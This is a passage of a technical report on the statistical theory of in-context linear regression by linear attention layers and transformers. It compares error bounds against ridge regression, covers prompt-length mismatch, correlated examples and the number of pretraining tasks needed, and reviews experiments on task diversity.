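The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and the variance, so it must hold for every distribution that has them. Here, once the examples are fixed, the prediction error on a Gaussian query with Gaussian noise is itself Gaussian. The squared error therefore exceeds 3.84 times its mean only 5 per cent of the time, and that mean varies little from prompt to prompt. In the noiseless case with many features, the Chebyshev bound at $\delta = 0.05$ is about 7.3 times the mean.

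Least squares varies more in this example, with a standard deviation of 4.6 in its squared error at 60 examples. The variance is finite only for $M > d+3$ (or $M < d-3$ in the overparametrised case), so Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound close to the peak.

### Against tuned ridge regression

In the table, the tuned step is never far behind ridge regression. Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this for inputs with any covariance. Their result assumes that the signal's variance $\tau^2\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is at most a constant multiple of the noise variance. Let $\mu_M = \sigma^2/(\tau^2M)$, which is the tuned ridge penalty for $M$ examples. Up to constant factors, the excess error of ridge regression is

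$$\tau^2\sum_i \min(\mu_M, \lambda_i),$$

with high probability over the prompt's inputs. The sum treats each direction separately. If its variance $\lambda_i$ is above $\mu_M$, the prompt is long enough to estimate the weight, at a cost of $\mu_M$. If it is below, ridge regression mostly ignores the direction and loses all of its signal, which costs $\lambda_i$.

For the linear attention layer, the excess error is of the same order as this sum plus a penalty for unequal prompt lengths:

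$$\tau^2(\mu_M - \mu_N)^2 \sum_i \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_N^2},\, \frac1{\lambda_i}\right)\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mu_M},\, 1\right).$$

When $M$ is close to $N$, the penalty is small and the layer's prediction error is within a constant factor of the best possible predictor's. Wu and colleagues call the layer Bayes optimal in this case, though this holds only up to the constant factor.

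The assumption about noise is essential too. Without noise, ridge regression becomes least squares and makes no error once $M \ge d$, while the layer always makes some. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* shows this dependence for isotropic inputs with $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 1$. For large $d$ and $M$ with ratio $\xi = d/M$, it bounds the total error of a tuned gradient step, relative to ridge regression, by

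$$1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2(1+\xi\sigma^2)(1+\sigma^2+1/\xi)} .$$

The step there uses inputs centred on their average in the prompt, which makes little difference for long prompts. With 40 features, 60 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound permits the step's error to be up to 17 per cent higher than ridge regression's, and in the table it is 5 per cent higher. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the bound permits about 40 times ridge regression's error.

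### When the test prompt is shorter or longer

A layer pretrained on long prompts shrinks its estimates very little, and it uses the same matrix on a short test prompt. Its extra error relative to ridge regression comes from directions with variance between $\mu_N$ and $\mu_M$. The layer still uses these directions, although $M$ examples are too few to estimate their weights, and each adds about $\mu_M$ to the prediction error. Ridge regression recomputes its penalty for the shorter prompt and effectively drops these directions, so each adds only its variance $\lambda_i$.

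Suppose $\Lambda$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i = i^{-2}$ and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$. With $N = 1000$, the layer uses the roughly 31 directions whose variance exceeds 1/1000. On a prompt of $M = 100$ examples, each of these directions adds about 1/100 to the error, for a total of about 0.31, and the remaining directions add about 0.03. Ridge regression uses only about 10 directions, which add about 0.10, and the rest add about as much again. Up to constants, the rates Wu and colleagues prove for this spectrum are $\sqrt N/M$ for the layer, about 0.32 here, and $1/\sqrt M$ for ridge regression, about 0.10 here.

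Evaluating the layer's exact error formula, and the random-matrix formula for ridge regression, fills in the constants. For a large number of features, the excess errors are:

| Predictor | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer pretrained on prompts of 100 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Layer pretrained on prompts of 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Tuned ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Relative to the other, each layer does best at the prompt length it was trained for. Even at that length, its excess error is about 1.6 times that of ridge regression, a gap that falls within the theorem's constant factors. On the short prompts, the layer pretrained on 1,000 examples has 2.7 times the excess error of ridge regression.

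A longer test prompt also leaves a gap, but this one is mostly due to bias. With 1,000 test examples, the layer pretrained on prompts of 100 examples has an error of 0.14, of which 0.13 is bias. Pretraining on prompts ten times as long would reduce the bias to 0.04. For this spectrum, the bias falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with the pretraining prompt length $N$, because there are always more low-variance directions that the layer has not yet learned to use. With a fixed number of features, however, the bias falls as $1/N^2$ once $N$ is large enough for all of them.

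How much a short prompt increases the error depends on how many directions fall between the two thresholds. If the eigenvalues halve from each direction to the next, few do, and Wu and colleagues find error rates of $(\log N)/M$ for the layer and $(\log M)/M$ for ridge regression. With $N = 1000$ and $M = 100$, the layer's rate is only 1.5 times that of ridge regression.

Equal variances can produce either extreme because they put all the directions on the same side of a threshold. Suppose $s$ directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. For $M$ well below $N$, Wu and colleagues show that the layer matches the rate of ridge regression if $s < M$ or $s > N^2/M$. Between these values it can do very badly. For example, with 500 isotropic features and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, a layer pretrained on prompts of 1,000 examples has an excess error of 2.75 on prompts of 100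 examples, compared with 0.90 for ridge regression and 1 for always predicting zero.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues also tested how prompt length affects trained models. They trained the matrix $A$ on prompts of 40 examples with 20 features and then varied the length of the test prompt, both for eigenvalues that halved at each step and for $\lambda_i = i^{-2}$. The trained model did almost as well as ridge regression when the test prompt had about 40 examples, but the gap was wider for much shorter prompts.

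### Examples that are not independent

All these formulas count examples as if each one brought new information. Neighbouring items in real sequences are often similar, which leaves less to learn from each of them. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out how much shorter a correlated prompt effectively is. Their inputs have isotropic features, but the inputs of examples $a$ and $b$ have correlation $K_{ab}$, in pretraining as well as at test time. The query is independent of the examples. The layer then performs as it would with

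$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k+\rho}\,M, \qquad k = \frac1M\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2,$$

independent examples, where $\rho$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. For independent examples $k$ is 1, and any correlation increases it.

The formula follows from the sampling error. Correlated inputs leave the average of $S$ unchanged but multiply its scatter by $k$, because similar inputs deviate from the average together. The label noise remains independent, so its contribution stays the same. In units of the signal variance, the sampling error per feature therefore rises from $(1+\rho)/M$ to $(k+\rho)/M$, ignoring small corrections.

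Suppose neighbouring examples have a correlation of 0.8, examples two places apart 0.64, and so on. Then $k$ is about 4.4 for a prompt of 60 examples. With as much noise as signal, the prompt is equivalent to about 22 independent examples. For 40 features, the tuned step's total error is about 1.79, compared with 1.57 for 60 independent examples. With noiseless labels, the prompt would be equivalent to only about 14 independent examples, because the scatter of the inputs is then the only source of sampling error.

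The correlations affect the error only through $k$, whereas in ordinary ridge regression the error also depends on other details of $K$. The result requires $k$ to stay bounded as prompts get longer. If correlations extend over a fixed share of the prompt, $k$ grows in proportion to $M$, and adding examples no longer increases the effective length.

Correlation between the examples and the query reduces the error, as it did for retrieved examples. In simulations by Letey and colleagues, the reduction was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, which can give more weight to the most relevant examples.

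## How many pretraining tasks are needed: bounds for finite samples

The formula for the best $A$ assumes infinitely many pretraining prompts. With only $T$ tasks, training has to estimate the $d^2$ entries of $A$ from one data point per task. With 100 features, $A$ has 10,000 entries, and ordinary regression would need well over 10,000 data points to estimate them all. Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that far fewer tasks can be enough when the features have very unequal variances.

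### One pass over the tasks

In their model the cross terms are zero and training adjusts $A$ directly. Each task supplies one prompt of $N$ examples and one labelled query, and training uses it once. Write $x_t$ and $y_t$ for the query of task $t$ and its label, and $b_t$ for its prompt's $b$. Stochastic gradient descent then updates the matrix by

$$A_t = A_{t-1} - \gamma_t\left(x_t^\top A_{t-1} b_t - y_t\right) x_t b_t^\top .$$

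The step size $\gamma_t$ starts at $\gamma_0$, stays constant for a stage of about $T/\log T$ tasks, and halves at the start of each new stage. The stage length, $T_{\text{eff}} = T/\log T$, is the *effective number of tasks*. Large steps bring $A$ near its target quickly, but noise from each new prompt then makes it fluctuate. The later, smaller steps average out this noise.

For the bound, choose coordinates in which $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_i$, and let $\beta_j$ be the variance of the $j$-th entry of $b$:

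$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left[\left(1+\frac1N\right)\tau^2\lambda_j + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{N}\right].$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ multiplies the query's $i$-th feature and the $j$-th entry of $b$, and this product has variance $\lambda_i\beta_j$. That number sets both the cost of an error in $A_{ij}$ and the speed at which training corrects it. If training starts from $A_0 = 0$, the expected loss exceeds that of the best matrix by at most a constant times

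$$\sum_i \lambda_i\beta_i a_i^2 \prod_{t=1}^T (1-\gamma_t\lambda_i\beta_i)^2 \;+\; \operatorname{Var}(y)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the best $A$.

The sum on the left is the error that would remain even if every step used the exact gradient of the population loss. It shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. It contains only diagonal entries because the off-diagonal ones start at their correct value of zero.

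The term on the right is the variance caused by having finitely many tasks. It has the same form as the excess error of least squares on a long prompt, $d\sigma^2/M$. All entries of $A$ can contribute to it, including the off-diagonal ones that ideally would not have changed during training. A larger $\gamma_0$ reduces the distance but increases the variance.

### Effective dimension

The *effective dimension* $D_{\text{eff}}$ replaces the number of coefficients:

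$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i\sum_j \min\left\{1,\ (T_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma_0\,\lambda_i\,\beta_j)^2\right\}.$$

Training takes roughly $1/(\gamma_0\lambda_i\beta_j)$ steps to learn the entry $A_{ij}$. The entry counts as one full coefficient if $T_{\text{eff}}$ is larger than that. If $T_{\text{eff}}$ is much smaller, training hardly changes the entry, so it picks up little noise and adds almost nothing to the count.

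Take 100 features with a total variance of 1, prompts of 200 examples, and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$. Set $\gamma_0 = 1/(\operatorname{tr}\Lambda \operatorname{tr}\mathbb{E}[bb^\top])$, which is the largest step the theorem allows, up to a constant. The variances either are all equal or halve from each feature to the next:

| Tasks $T$ | $T_{\text{eff}}$ | $D_{\text{eff}}$, equal variances | $D_{\text{eff}}$, halving variances |
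|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 118 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 8,686 | 7,545 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 72,382 | 10,000 | 80 |

When each variance is half the previous one, 100,000 tasks give an effective dimension of 51, although the matrix has 10,000 entries. If we leave out the theorem's unspecified constant, the remaining distance is about 0.010 and the variance term is about 0.012. The best layer improves on always predicting zero by 0.93, so the bound guarantees most of that improvement unless the constant is large.

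With equal variances, $\gamma_0\lambda_i\beta_j$ is $1/d^2$ for every entry, so all entries become learnable at the same time, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the smaller of $d^2$ and $T_{\text{eff}}^2/d^2$. At 100,000 tasks, the bound is useless because its variance term is 1.7, while the best layer improves on always predicting zero by only 0.50. At 10,000 tasks, the effective dimension is small only because training has barely started, and about two thirds of the initial excess loss remains.

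In the worst case, the variances are equal, and once $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds $d^2$, $D_{\text{eff}} = d^2$ and the bound is of order $d^2/T$, up to logarithms. The required number of tasks is independent of the dimension, as Wu and colleagues describe it, only if the variances fall quickly enough.

### Rates for three spectra

Wu and colleagues work out how the bound behaves for three families of eigenvalues, with $\sigma^2$, $\tau^2$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ all equal to 1 and the same large step size:

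| Eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ | Condition | Order of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1/s$ in $s$ directions, else 0 | $N \le s \le d$, $T_{\text{eff}} \le s^2$ | $\frac Ns + \frac{T_{\text{eff}}}{s^2}$ |
| $1/s$ in $s$ directions, else 0 | $N \le s \le d$, $T_{\text{eff}} > s^2$ | $\frac{s^2}{T_{\text{eff}}}$ |
| $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$ | $T_{\text{eff}}$ far above $N^3$ | $T_{\text{eff}}^{\frac1a-1}\left(1 + N^{-\frac1a}\log T_{\text{eff}} + T_{\text{eff}}^{-\frac1{2a}}N^{2-\frac1{2a}}\right)$ |
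| $2^{-i}$ | $T_{\text{eff}}$ far above $N^3$ | $\frac{N^2 + \log^2 T_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}}$ |

When the variances are equal and the step size is large, the upper bound first rises with the number of tasks, though this does not necessarily mean that training gets worse. Always predicting zero comes within about $N/s$ of the best layer, so the guarantee is informative only when $s^2/T_{\text{eff}}$ drops below $N/s$. For $s = N = 100$, this requires about 10,000 effective tasks, or 117,000 actual ones.

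The entry $A_{ij}$ is learnable if $\lambda_i\beta_j$ is large enough. When each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the number of learnable entries grows only as $\log^2 T_{\text{eff}}$, which is the effective dimension. The $N^2$ comes from how far the weights still are from their optimum. A longer prompt lets the best layer use directions with smaller eigenvalues, which training learns last.

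For prompts of 200 examples, $N^3$ is 8 million. None of the task counts in the earlier table meet the condition on $N^3$, so the last two rows do not apply to them. The full theorem does apply, so the example used it directly.

### How the proof works

The proof follows the error $\Delta_t = A_t - A$, where $A$ is the best matrix. Subtracting $A$ from both sides of the update gives

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} - \gamma_t\, x_t x_t^\top \Delta_{t-1}\, b_t b_t^\top - \gamma_t Z_t, \qquad Z_t = (x_t^\top A b_t - y_t)\,x_t b_t^\top .$$

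The matrix $Z_t$ is the gradient that prompt $t$ would produce at the best $A$. Its average is zero by the definition of the best $A$. The error therefore follows a linear recursion with random coefficients and added noise. Wu and colleagues split the error into a bias part, which starts from the initial error and has no noise, and a variance part, which starts from zero and accumulates the noise. The excess loss is at most twice the sum of the two.

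The difficulty is that the excess loss depends on squares of the error. The products of all pairs of entries of $\Delta_t$ form an array with $d^4$ numbers, and each update mixes them. But the loss itself needs only the squared entries, weighted by $\lambda_i\beta_j$. Restricting the recursion to diagonal matrices reduces the problem to $d^2$ numbers. If $v_{ij}$ bounds the average squared noise in entry $ij$, each update replaces it by

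$$(1-\gamma_t\lambda_i\beta_j)^2\, v_{ij} + c\,\gamma_t^2\left(\operatorname{Var}(y) + \textstyle\sum_{k,l}\lambda_k\beta_l v_{kl}\right)\lambda_i\beta_j ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The only remaining link between entries is the sum, which is the current variance part of the excess loss. The limit on $\gamma_0$ keeps it from feeding on itself.

This recursion also explains the form of the effective dimension. If training is long enough to learn an entry, the squared noise in that entry settles at a level proportional to the step size. As the step size decays, the entry's contribution to the excess risk falls to about $\operatorname{Var}(y)/T_{\text{eff}}$. If training barely changes an entry, the noise adds up over $T_{\text{eff}}$ steps, and this contribution is multiplied by $(T_{\text{eff}}\gamma_0\lambda_i\beta_j)^2$.

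The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, an isotropic Gaussian task prior, and a fixed prompt length in pretraining. The starting matrix must be diagonal in the same coordinates as $\Lambda$, a condition the zero matrix meets. More importantly, the theorem applies only to training $A$ directly, where the loss is convex. Wu and colleagues left open how many tasks are needed to train the attention weights whose product is $A$. The theorem also does not cover repeated passes over the same tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a related case, in which ridge regression fits $A$ to a whole batch of prompts with repeated tasks. The next section covers the exact error curves for such settings.

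### The experiments

In 2023 Wu and colleagues trained the matrix on 100 features, each with half the variance of the one before, using $\sigma = \tau = 1$ and prompts of 200 examples in both pretraining and testing. They varied the number of tasks from 10 to 100,000. As the number of tasks grew, the error on new tasks fell and approached that of tuned ridge regression. The same happened when the variances were $i^{-2}$. With 100,000 tasks, changing the number of features between 10 and 100 made little difference in either case.

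The same trend appeared in a three-layer transformer trained using Adam, with 64 prompts per task, 40 examples per prompt, 20 features and eigenvalues $i^{-4}$. The spectra in all these experiments decay quickly, so the results support the claim that weak directions add little to the number of tasks needed, but they do not test the $d^2/T$ rate for equal variances.

### Bounds that count parameters

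Earlier in 2023, Bai, Chen and colleagues had used *uniform convergence* in *Transformers as Statisticians* to bound the excess loss from finite pretraining. This method bounds the gap between the average loss on the pretraining prompts and the population loss for all allowed weights at once. If that gap is small for all of them, the weights with the lowest training loss must also have close to the lowest population loss.

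Their models are transformers with several layers, and the attention uses a ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of a softmax. Bai, Chen and colleagues first construct weights that nearly compute least squares, using a number of layers proportional to the condition number $\kappa$, up to logarithms. They then apply uniform convergence to all transformers of that size. For linear regression, half the squared error exceeds that of each task's best linear predictor by at most the order of

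$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{T}} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{N},$$

up to logarithms. The first part is the cost of finite pretraining, and the second is the usual error of least squares on a prompt of $N$ examples.

The square root makes a large difference. For 20 features with $\kappa = 1$, reducing the pretraining term to 0.01 takes about 4 million tasks. With a label variance of 1, the worst case of Wu and colleagues takes about 40,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For the pretraining term to fall below $d\sigma^2/N$, $T$ must exceed about $\kappa^2N^2/\sigma^4$. (The paper gives $\kappa^2N/\sigma^2$, which does not follow from its bound.)

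The general bound grows with the model's width and its number of layers and heads, because it must hold for every weight setting. It counts every entry of a weight matrix in full, even entries that the data make irrelevant, whereas the effective dimension gives those entries less weight. Wu and colleagues call the uniform-convergence bounds crude for this reason.

In exchange, the method covers many more problems, because it does not need Gaussian inputs or a particular task prior. Any learning procedure that a transformer can imitate yields a pretraining guarantee. Bai, Chen and colleagues derive guarantees for sparse regression, prompts with different noise levels, and logistic regression. These guarantees can be very weak. In the logistic case the pretraining term is $\sqrt{d^5N/T}$, so with 20 features and 100 examples it falls below 1 only after 320 million tasks. The guarantees also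 assume that training finds the lowest possible training loss, while Wu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that one can run.

### Bounds from stability

Language models learn to predict at every position of a sequence, so one prompt of $N$ examples gives $N$ predictions to learn from. These predictions are not independent, because they share examples. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) handles this dependence using *algorithmic stability*. A learner is stable if replacing one of $m$ examples in the prompt changes its expected loss by at most $K/m$, for some constant $K$.

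Linear attention has this property if inputs and labels are bounded, since replacing one example changes $b$ by a multiple of $1/m$. In general, stability limits how far one example can influence all the later predictions. Adding up $K/m$ over the positions gives about $K\log N$. For a model with $p$ trainable weights, the excess loss is then at most of order

$$(1 + K\log N)\sqrt{\frac{p}{NT}},$$

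up to logarithms. So longer prompts help as much as more tasks do. But this is the loss on new prompts from the same $T$ tasks. For unseen tasks, the bound adds a gap of order $\sqrt{p/T}$, which longer prompts do not reduce.

The result covers any stable learner with a bounded loss, including softmax transformers and prompts that follow a dynamical system instead of containing independent examples. For a softmax transformer with $D$ layers, Li, Ildiz and colleagues prove stability with

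$$K = 2L\left((1+\Gamma)e^{\Gamma}\right)^D,$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the loss can change and $\Gamma$ limits the size of the attention weights. They regard the exponential growth with depth as tolerable because transformers are not very deep. But with $\Gamma = 1$ and 12 layers, $K$ is already about $1.3\times10^9\,L$. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is then empty at any realistic prompt length. Their measurements are more encouraging: when they replaced an example in the prompt of a GPT-2 model and flipped its label, the harm to later predictions shrank as the prompt grew.

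They also measured the error on unseen tasks for isotropic inputs and noiseless labels, with 5, 10 and 20 features. The error curves nearly coincided when the models had the same $N/d$ and the same $T/d^2$. Varying the number of parameters by a factor of up to 64 had little effect. This is evidence that the number of pretraining tasks needed does not grow with model size in the way the $p$ in these bounds suggests.

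This $d^2$ has a different explanation from the similar worst case for linear attention. Wu and colleagues drew one prompt per task, so their $d^2$ is a number of prompts. Li, Ildiz and colleagues drew unlimited prompts from each of their $T$ tasks. With unlimited prompts, a linear attention layer with zero cross terms would learn the matrix from the earlier formula, with the task covariance $C$ replaced by the average of $ww^\top$ over the $T$ tasks. For isotropic tasks, that average is close to $C$ once $T$ is well above $d$. The GPT-2 models needed more tasks than this, and Li, Ildiz and colleagues note that their training may not use tasks as efficiently as possible.

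### Bounds from 2026 for wider classes of models

Several papers from 2026 bound the error when the tasks are nonlinear or the model is a larger transformer. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the longest prompt used in pretraining from the possibly shorter one at test time, and bounds the excess risk both for models that predict the next token and for those that fill in masked tokens. Three others study how the required number of tasks depends on the structure of the problem, but none of them improves on the $d^2/T$ rate for a linear attention layer on linear regression.

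Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, study linear attention with learned nonlinear features. Their prompt contains inputs but no labels, and the model has to infer from the distribution of the inputs which function to apply. If each of $T$ tasks comes with a context of $T^3$ inputs, the squared error falls as

$$T^{-\xi/\left(2\xi+\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\right)},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\xi$ is larger when fewer input directions matter, and $\gamma > 1$ is larger when the input distributions stay closer to a reference Gaussian. The exponent does not depend on the number of features, although the constant does. For $\xi = \gamma = 2$ the rate is $T^{-1/3}$, and it can never be faster than $T^{-1/2}$.

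Because the context length is tied to $T^3$, the final rate does not show the separate effects of prompt length and number of tasks. The contexts must also be very long: 1,000 tasks would need a billion inputs each. The theorem is not useful for the regression problem in this report, where all tasks share one input distribution. Unlabelled inputs therefore give no information about $w$, and the best prediction from them is always zero. Liu and Zhou study how well a model can adapt when the inputs themselves identify the task.

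Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, consider softmax transformers and labelled examples without noise. They construct a three-layer model that stores a set of representative functions. Softmax weights compare the prompt with the stored functions, and the prediction is a weighted average of the values these functions take near the query. The number of functions needed to cover the task family to within a distance $r$ grows as $r^{-d_f}$, which defines the family's dimension $d_f$. The input domain has a dimension $d_x$ in the same sense. If the functions have smoothness $\alpha \le 1$, the error of the model with the lowest training loss is at most of order

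$$N^{-1/3} + \left(\frac{N^2}{T}\right)^{2/(q+2)}, \qquad q = d_f + \frac{3d_x}{\alpha},$$

up to logarithms. Prompt length and number of tasks now have separate terms. With enough tasks, only $N^{-1/3}$ remains, and its exponent does not depend on any dimension. The reason is that the prompt only has to identify a function from a family the model already knows. But the model also grows with the prompt length, so $T$ has to grow faster than $N^2$.

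For linear functions of 20 features, $d_f$ and $d_x$ are both 20 and $\alpha$ is 1, so $q$ is 80. Because the theorem does not use linearity, its error terms shrink slowly in this case. Halving the pretraining term would take about two trillion times as many tasks, whereas doubling the tasks is roughly enough for linear attention. The prompt-length term also shrinks more slowly than the best linear layer's own error, which falls as $1/N$.

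To illustrate the benefit they want to explain, Shi and colleagues pretrained one transformer on all quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional subset. On new tasks from the subset, with four examples, the transformer pretrained on the subset had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.67 for the one pretrained on all the quadratics. Ridge regression on all 21 coefficients had an error of about 0.68. In linear attention, this kind of knowledge about the tasks enters through the task covariance $C$.

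Other families of functions have no such small dimension. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, assume only that the functions are smooth and that the inputs lie near a collection of curved surfaces, whose number may grow with the prompt length. They split the error of a softmax transformer into four terms: the error of the best possible method with $N$ examples, the error from approximating that method with a transformer, the error from pretraining on finitely many tasks, and the error from imperfect training. The third term is at most of order $N^c/T$, up to logarithmic factors.

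The exponent $c$ is an unspecified constant, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many tasks are needed. It does show that a number polynomial in $N$ is enough for the error from having only $N$ examples to dominate. For a single surface of dimension $d_x$ and functions of smoothness $\alpha$, that error is of order $N^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_x)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, a two-dimensional surface and 10,000 examples, it is about 0.01. If the inputs are spread evenly over 100 such surfaces, it rises to about 0.1, because each surface gets only 100 examples.

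Seo and Kim also prove that, for the hardest task distributions, no amount of pretraining can reduce the error below this order. This does not contradict the dimension-free $N^{-1/3}$ result of Shi and colleagues. In the hardest distributions, each new function has so many independent local variations that the model can learn about them only from examples in the prompt, not from earlier tasks.

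## Exact learning curves in high dimension, and the results side by side

Most of the bounds in the previous section contain unspecified constants, so we cannot use them to calculate the error for a particular number of prompts. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the linear layer as the number of features grows without limit and the amounts of data grow in fixed proportion to it. Random fluctuations then average out, and the error settles at a value that we can calculate.

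Their set-up distinguishes the number of distinct task vectors, $T$, from the number of pretraining prompts, $n$. Each prompt uses one of the $T$ task vectors, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. As $d$ grows, the ratios $N/d$, $T/d$ and $n/d^2$ stay fixed. Letey explains that these are the right ratios because a prompt needs on the order of $d$ examples to determine a task vector, and pretraining needs on the order of $d$ task vectors to reveal their covariance. The number of prompts is compared with $d^2$ because the matrix $A$ has $d^2$ entries and each prompt supplies one equation for them.

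Below, the inputs are isotropic with variance 1 and the entries of the task vectors have variance $1/d$, so the signal in the labels has variance 1 in any dimension. The noise has variance $\rho$.

### The peak at $n = d^2$

Pretraining chooses the $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^n \left(x_t^\top A\, b_t - y_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is ridge regression with $d^2$ unknowns, so the solution has a closed form. Its average error is harder to calculate because it depends on the eigenvalues of a $d^2 \times d^2$ random matrix with dependent entries. Lu and colleagues calculate it using random matrix theory. Some steps are heuristic, but the results closely match simulations with 100 features.

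The formula is simplest when every prompt has its own task and the penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero. Let $z = (1+\rho)\,d/N$. With unlimited prompts, the layer learns $A = I/(1+z)$ and has an error of

$$E_* = \rho + \frac{z}{1+z}.$$

With $n$ prompts, the limiting error becomes

$$E_*\,\frac{n}{n-d^2}\ \text{ if } n > d^2, \qquad \frac{1-n/d^2}{1+z} + \frac{E_*}{1-n/d^2}\ \text{ if } n < d^2 .$$

Apart from small corrections, these are the least-squares formulas from the section on finite prompts, with $d^2$ coefficients instead of $d$, $n$ data points instead of $M$, and $E_*$ in the role of the noise variance. For 100 features, prompts of 1,000 examples and $\rho = 0.01$, they give:

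| Pretraining prompts | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.66 |
| 9,000 | 1.11 |
| 11,000 | 1.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |
| unlimited | 0.10 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.01, so the layer does worse than that with 9,000 or 11,000 prompts. At $n = d^2 = 10{,}000$ its error is infinite. This is double descent again, now in the number of pretraining prompts. Near the peak, the layer has just enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, and doing so makes some combinations of the entries of $A$ huge.

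Unlike the peak in ordinary least squares, this peak remains when the labels have no noise, because $E_*$ is still $z/(1+z)$ when $\rho = 0$. Even the best $A$ makes errors on finite prompts, and those errors act as noise in the fit.

A penalty on $A$ flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues also doubt that the peak would appear when training uses fresh data at every step, as language model training mostly does. The peak is therefore a risk when fitting a fixed set of prompts exactly, and has little bearing on the one-pass training that Wu and colleagues analyse.

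### An experiment on task diversity

Instead of performing regression, a model pretrained on only $T$ tasks could identify which training task the prompt comes from and use that task's vector. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers do this.

If the $T$ training tasks are equally likely, the best possible predictor uses a weighted average of their vectors,

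$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{-\ell_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i} e^{-\ell_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the total squared error of $w_i$ on the prompt's examples. This *memorising predictor* is optimal on the training tasks but can be poor on new ones, since it only ever averages vectors it has stored. Ridge regression is optimal on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian prior.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on regressions with 8 features and prompts of up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, its errors matched those of the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor.

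They then trained on more prompts while keeping the set of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training moved the transformer towards memorisation. Above the threshold, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss.

Insufficient training does not seem to explain the threshold. For a smaller model, it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and training four times as long did not change it. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold, while making the small model larger raised it. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the transformer was memorising tasks imprecisely, by comparing it with a predictor that blurs each stored task into a small Gaussian cloud. The transformer did better on new tasks, even against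 the best amount of blurring.

The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 features, so it grew about linearly with the dimension. By contrast, the memorising predictor would need exponentially many tasks to cover the space of possible task vectors.

### The transition at $T = d$

The linear layer also has a transition, and here it is possible to see exactly what changes. Let

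$$\hat C = \frac dT\sum_{i=1}^T w_i w_i^\top$$

be the covariance of the training tasks, scaled so that its eigenvalues average about 1. With unlimited prompts from these tasks, the layer learns

$$A = \hat C\,(\hat C + zI)^{-1}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a general task covariance, with the training tasks' own covariance in place of the prior's. In a direction where $\hat C$ has eigenvalue $r$, the layer retains a share $a = r/(r+z)$ of the task vector. Averaged over directions, the errors are

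$$\text{new tasks: } \rho + \operatorname{mean}\left[(1-a)^2 + z a^2\right], \qquad \text{training tasks: } \rho + \operatorname{mean}\left[r(1-a)^2 + z a^2\right].$$

The first term in each bracket is the signal lost through shrinkage, and the second is sampling error. The formulas differ only in the factor $r$, because the training tasks have more signal in some directions than in others.

If $T < d$, the training tasks span only $T$ dimensions. In the remaining $d - T$ directions $r$ is zero, so the layer learns to ignore them. This doesn't raise the error on the training tasks, but the layer misses any signal a new task has in those directions. For long prompts, $z$ goes to zero and the layer reproduces the rest of the signal, so the gap between the two errors is $1 - T/d$. The gap reaches zero at $T = d$, when the tasks span the whole space, and stays zero for larger $T$.

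For prompts of $N = 10d$ examples, $\rho = 0.01$ and unlimited prompts, the formulas give:

| Distinct tasks $T/d$ | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With finite prompts the change is gradual, and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to $d/T$. Below the transition, the layer stores only the subspace that the training tasks span, not the tasks themselves, although Lu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from memorising to generalising. At $T = d/2$, the layer's error on training tasks is 0.06, while the memorising predictor would identify the task from a long prompt and have an error close to the noise variance of 0.01.

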